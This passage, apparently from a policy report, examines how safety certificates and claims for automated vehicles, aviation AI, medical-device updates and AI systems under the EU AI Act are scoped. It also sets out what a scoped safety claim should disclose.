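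| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Often the provider itself | A person can stop the system | Provider for foreseeable misuse, deployer for ignoring the instructions |

### Automated driving

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. The manufacturer sets the operational design domain. The vehicle must recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light and type of road, and anticipate leaving its domain. At the edge of the domain, it must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². Stopping at that rate takes 12.5 m from 36 km/h and about 24 m from 50 km/h, so a vehicle that detects the edge only on reaching it will stop outside its domain.

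The regulation's list of conditions does not include the road's grip. Rain is a useful warning of poor grip, but a road can stay slippery after the rain stops. Manufacturers may add conditions to the list, so a careful manufacturer could add grip.

To be approved, the vehicle must pose no more risk than a manually driven vehicle would in comparable services and situations within the domain, so an approved vehicle may still crash. The manufacturer proposes the criteria for judging the risk, and the authority assesses the evidence.

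A narrower domain can support a stricter requirement. Driverless vehicles in general must avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an automated parking system must avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in its path, but it may not exceed 30 km/h. A car with the delivery vehicle's brakes and reaction time would need 7.8 m to stop from that speed, so it would have to go more slowly wherever somebody could step out closer than that.

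The manufacturer also specifies the smallest road user that the parking system can detect, and the tests use an object of that size. The manufacturer's choice of scope therefore partly determines how difficult the tests are. As a safeguard, the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand extra scenarios. The manufacturer remains solely responsible for compliance, even if another company runs the car park.

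In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them is UN Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The regulations take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

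Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft technical regulation, explains that manufacturers must describe the domain's geography, roads, weather, lighting and traffic, then present a safety case for it. The draft requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but sets no numerical performance thresholds. The defender of safe-distance rules for self-driving cars adopted the same narrow verb, "cause", under criticism.

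According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the UN working group left for later work a common vocabulary for describing domains and rules for remote assistance. Without a common vocabulary, two manufacturers may describe the same streets in different terms, which makes their claims hard to compare. The San Francisco power cut showed why remote assistance also matters.

Countries still have to bring the technical regulation into their own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country can decline if it notifies the UN forum of its reasons. Sidley says the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

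Under the international rules published on EUR-Lex, drivers using driver assistance remain responsible for supervising the system. Only a fully automated system may let the driver disengage, and only inside its operating domain.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far issued proposals and guidance for machine learning, but no binding rules. It published detailed draft specifications in November 2025 and a proposed new version of its guidance in June 2026. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 that would apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

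In a paper for other regulators, EASA (2026) explains that applicants must show that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". EASA suggests authorities ask where the domain ends and what the system should not be used for. The required evidence increases with the risk and how much people rely on the system. A software tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

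A machine-learning component has its own domain in addition to the aircraft's. Torens and Gupta define this domain as the operating conditions that match the component's training data, and it may be narrower than the range of conditions in which the aircraft flies. For example, a camera system for finding runways might be trained on images of rain by day and clear skies at dusk, but not rain at dusk, when the aircraft may also have to land. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on deriving the component's domain from the aircraft's.

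At the edge of the operating domain, the proposals rely largely on people. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for training, alerts and a realistic way to override the system and recover. For advanced automation, where people intervene rarely or not at all, EASA lists who remains responsible as a question for authorities to raise with applicants.

### Approving medical updates in advance

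A scope can cover future versions of a system as well as its conditions of use. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers can get a range of updates approved in advance by submitting a plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected effects. The FDA reviews it with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without applying again.

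Suppose a program marks possible tumours on scans. Its plan might allow retraining for new scanners if the updated program finds at least 90% of the tumours in a set of test scans and wrongly marks at most 10% of healthy scans. The plan would not allow the manufacturer to release a version that found only 88% of the tumours. It also would not cover a version for diagnosing a different disease, however well that version performed.

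The FDA therefore approves the test for updates instead of each update, much as Scrivens's gates decide which changes to accept. If each bad update independently has a 5% chance of passing, a manufacturer that tries 20 bad updates has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A good plan would limit repeated attempts or require fresh test data.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application. The guidance creates no legally enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out. An individual plan has more force, because it determines which updates can skip a new application.

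### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 defines the scope of an AI system's use mainly by its intended purpose. A provider develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system at work. The provider specifies the intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. Advertising is part of that specification, so a provider that advertises broad uses can't limit the intended purpose by listing only narrow ones in the manual.

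Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a manager might send the delivery vehicle into the yard. The provider would have to assess that risk even if it wrote "indoor use only" in the manual.

For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, providers check their own compliance. The people overseeing a system must be able to notice anomalies and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure, but the Act doesn't limit how long they may take to react. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

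The Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's plans. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not trigger another assessment.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses. AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover has until 2 August 2028. Mills still gave the December 2027 date at the end of November 2026. Raposo (2026), who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and thinks they only bought time.

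### Why general-purpose models fit badly

The manufacturer of a braking controller decides what the controller is for and can test it under the conditions of that use. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know whether a customer will use it to write advertisements or to rank job applicants. The customer knows the use but often has access to the model only over the internet, so cannot inspect its weights or training data. The developer may also replace the model after the customer has tested it.

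The Act responds by regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. It divides the duties as follows:

- **Model developer:** documents the model and tells companies that build on it about its capabilities and limits. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.
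- **System provider:** defines the intended purpose, manages the risks and shows that the finished system complies.
- **Deployer:** uses the system as instructed, supervises it and reports problems.

Mills notes that a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use.

Suppose a recruitment agency uses a general chatbot to rank applicants. The agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system and, once the duties apply, will have to show that the system is accurate and robust. But it can only send the chatbot questions and read the answers. The chatbot's original provider must normally supply the necessary information, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Ruling them out may deter the agency, but it does not block the use. This exemption also gives the original provider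 a reason to narrow the chatbot's stated scope without limiting what the chatbot will do.

The duties on model developers partly fill this gap because they apply however the customer uses the model. The EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce these duties in August 2026. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But a developer's general evaluation cannot show that the agency's ranking is fair or accurate, so the agency still needs evidence about its own use of the model.

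### What a scoped claim should state

Agarwal proposes that anyone making a safety claim disclose which of soundness, completeness and tractability they give up, what the remaining guarantee covers, and what falls outside it. The description of what is covered should include the domain, the specification and any accepted error rate.

Agarwal applies this to OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. The figure is accurate for the internal test set but does not bound behaviour beyond it. A relative figure also needs a baseline. GPT-4 failed on 1.8% of the test prompts if GPT-3.5 failed on 10%, but on only 0.18% if GPT-3.5 failed on 1%.

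The first disclosure needs explaining to people outside the field. Giving up completeness does not weaken the certificates a verifier issues, but giving up soundness does. Users mainly need to know whether the claim is a proof or a statistical estimate.

Agarwal's three disclosures omit several things that the combined guarantee depends on. A claim should also state its assumptions, what happens at the edge of the operating domain, which changes invalidate the claim and who is responsible for it. The table applies this to invented claims about two systems, a vehicle and a software agent that answers customers and can issue refunds and send emails. The vehicle's claim is that it stops before reaching any stationary obstacle. The agent's claim is that no refund exceeds $100, that no account receives more than $500 a day, and that a second model blocks emails that would leak personal data.

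| | Delivery vehicle | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Property given up | Completeness | Completeness for refunds, soundness for emails |
| Covered | Speeds up to 10 m/s on dry indoor floors | Every refund made through the payment function, and emails prompted by attacks like the 300 in the test |
| Assumed | Braking of at least 5 m/s², a reaction time of at most 0.1 s and a distance error of at most 0.5 m | The agent has no other way to make payments, and account records are correct |
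| Outside | Wet floors, moving people, falling loads and blocked fire exits | Several accounts with one owner, bad advice and new kinds of attack |
| At the edge | A moisture sensor slows the vehicle and makes the code assume weaker brakes | Larger refunds wait for a person, as do all emails if the second model is unavailable |
| Ends when | The brakes, tyres, sensors or braking code change | The payment code changes; for emails, also when either model changes |
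| Who answers | The manufacturer for the claim, the warehouse for keeping the vehicle indoors | The company that runs the agent |

The vehicle must start braking when the measured gap falls to 11.5 m, to allow for the sensor error. The claim should also include a warning that a vehicle entering a wet patch at speed may not stop in time, even if the moisture sensor reacts at once.

The agent's two guarantees need to be stated separately. The refund limits hold whatever the language model does, so the company can replace the model without a new proof. The email claim rests on a test in which the second model missed none of 300 attacks, which gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of similar attacks. A new model would require a new test.

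The proof covers only the two refund limits, and an attacker with 1,000 accounts could obtain $500,000 in a day without breaking either. A company worried about that loss needs a limit on total daily refunds, because a better proof of the existing limits would not prevent it.

### How the public may read a certificate

People may conclude from a regulator's approval of a driverless taxi that it is safe everywhere. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, warns against treating the new UN rules as "the definitive validation of this technology". The Autopilot crashes give the worry some support, since drivers used the system outside the limits in Tesla's manual. They show that written limits can fail to control behaviour, but they do not show how people interpret a regulator's certificate.

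Misreading a certificate's scope does the most harm when users have to enforce that scope themselves. A passenger who believes a taxi can drive in snow is in little danger if the taxi reliably detects snow and does not start. The EU's requirement that driverless vehicles detect the boundaries of their operating domain therefore protects people who never read the certificate. Bystanders benefit too, though they remain exposed to harms that the certificate leaves out, such as a stopped taxi blocking an ambulance.

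This objection applies more strongly to chatbots because their limits often exist only as text. If a chatbot is certified for questions about medicine doses, users may also trust its legal advice. A scope notice would help some users, but a product that answers only dosing questions would protect more. If the provider can't build such a product, a prominent safety label could lead users to trust the chatbot more than the evidence supports. The regulator could then require the provider to state the limits on the label, such as "tested for adult doses of 50 common medicines", and forbid it to advertise the chatbot simply as certified safe.
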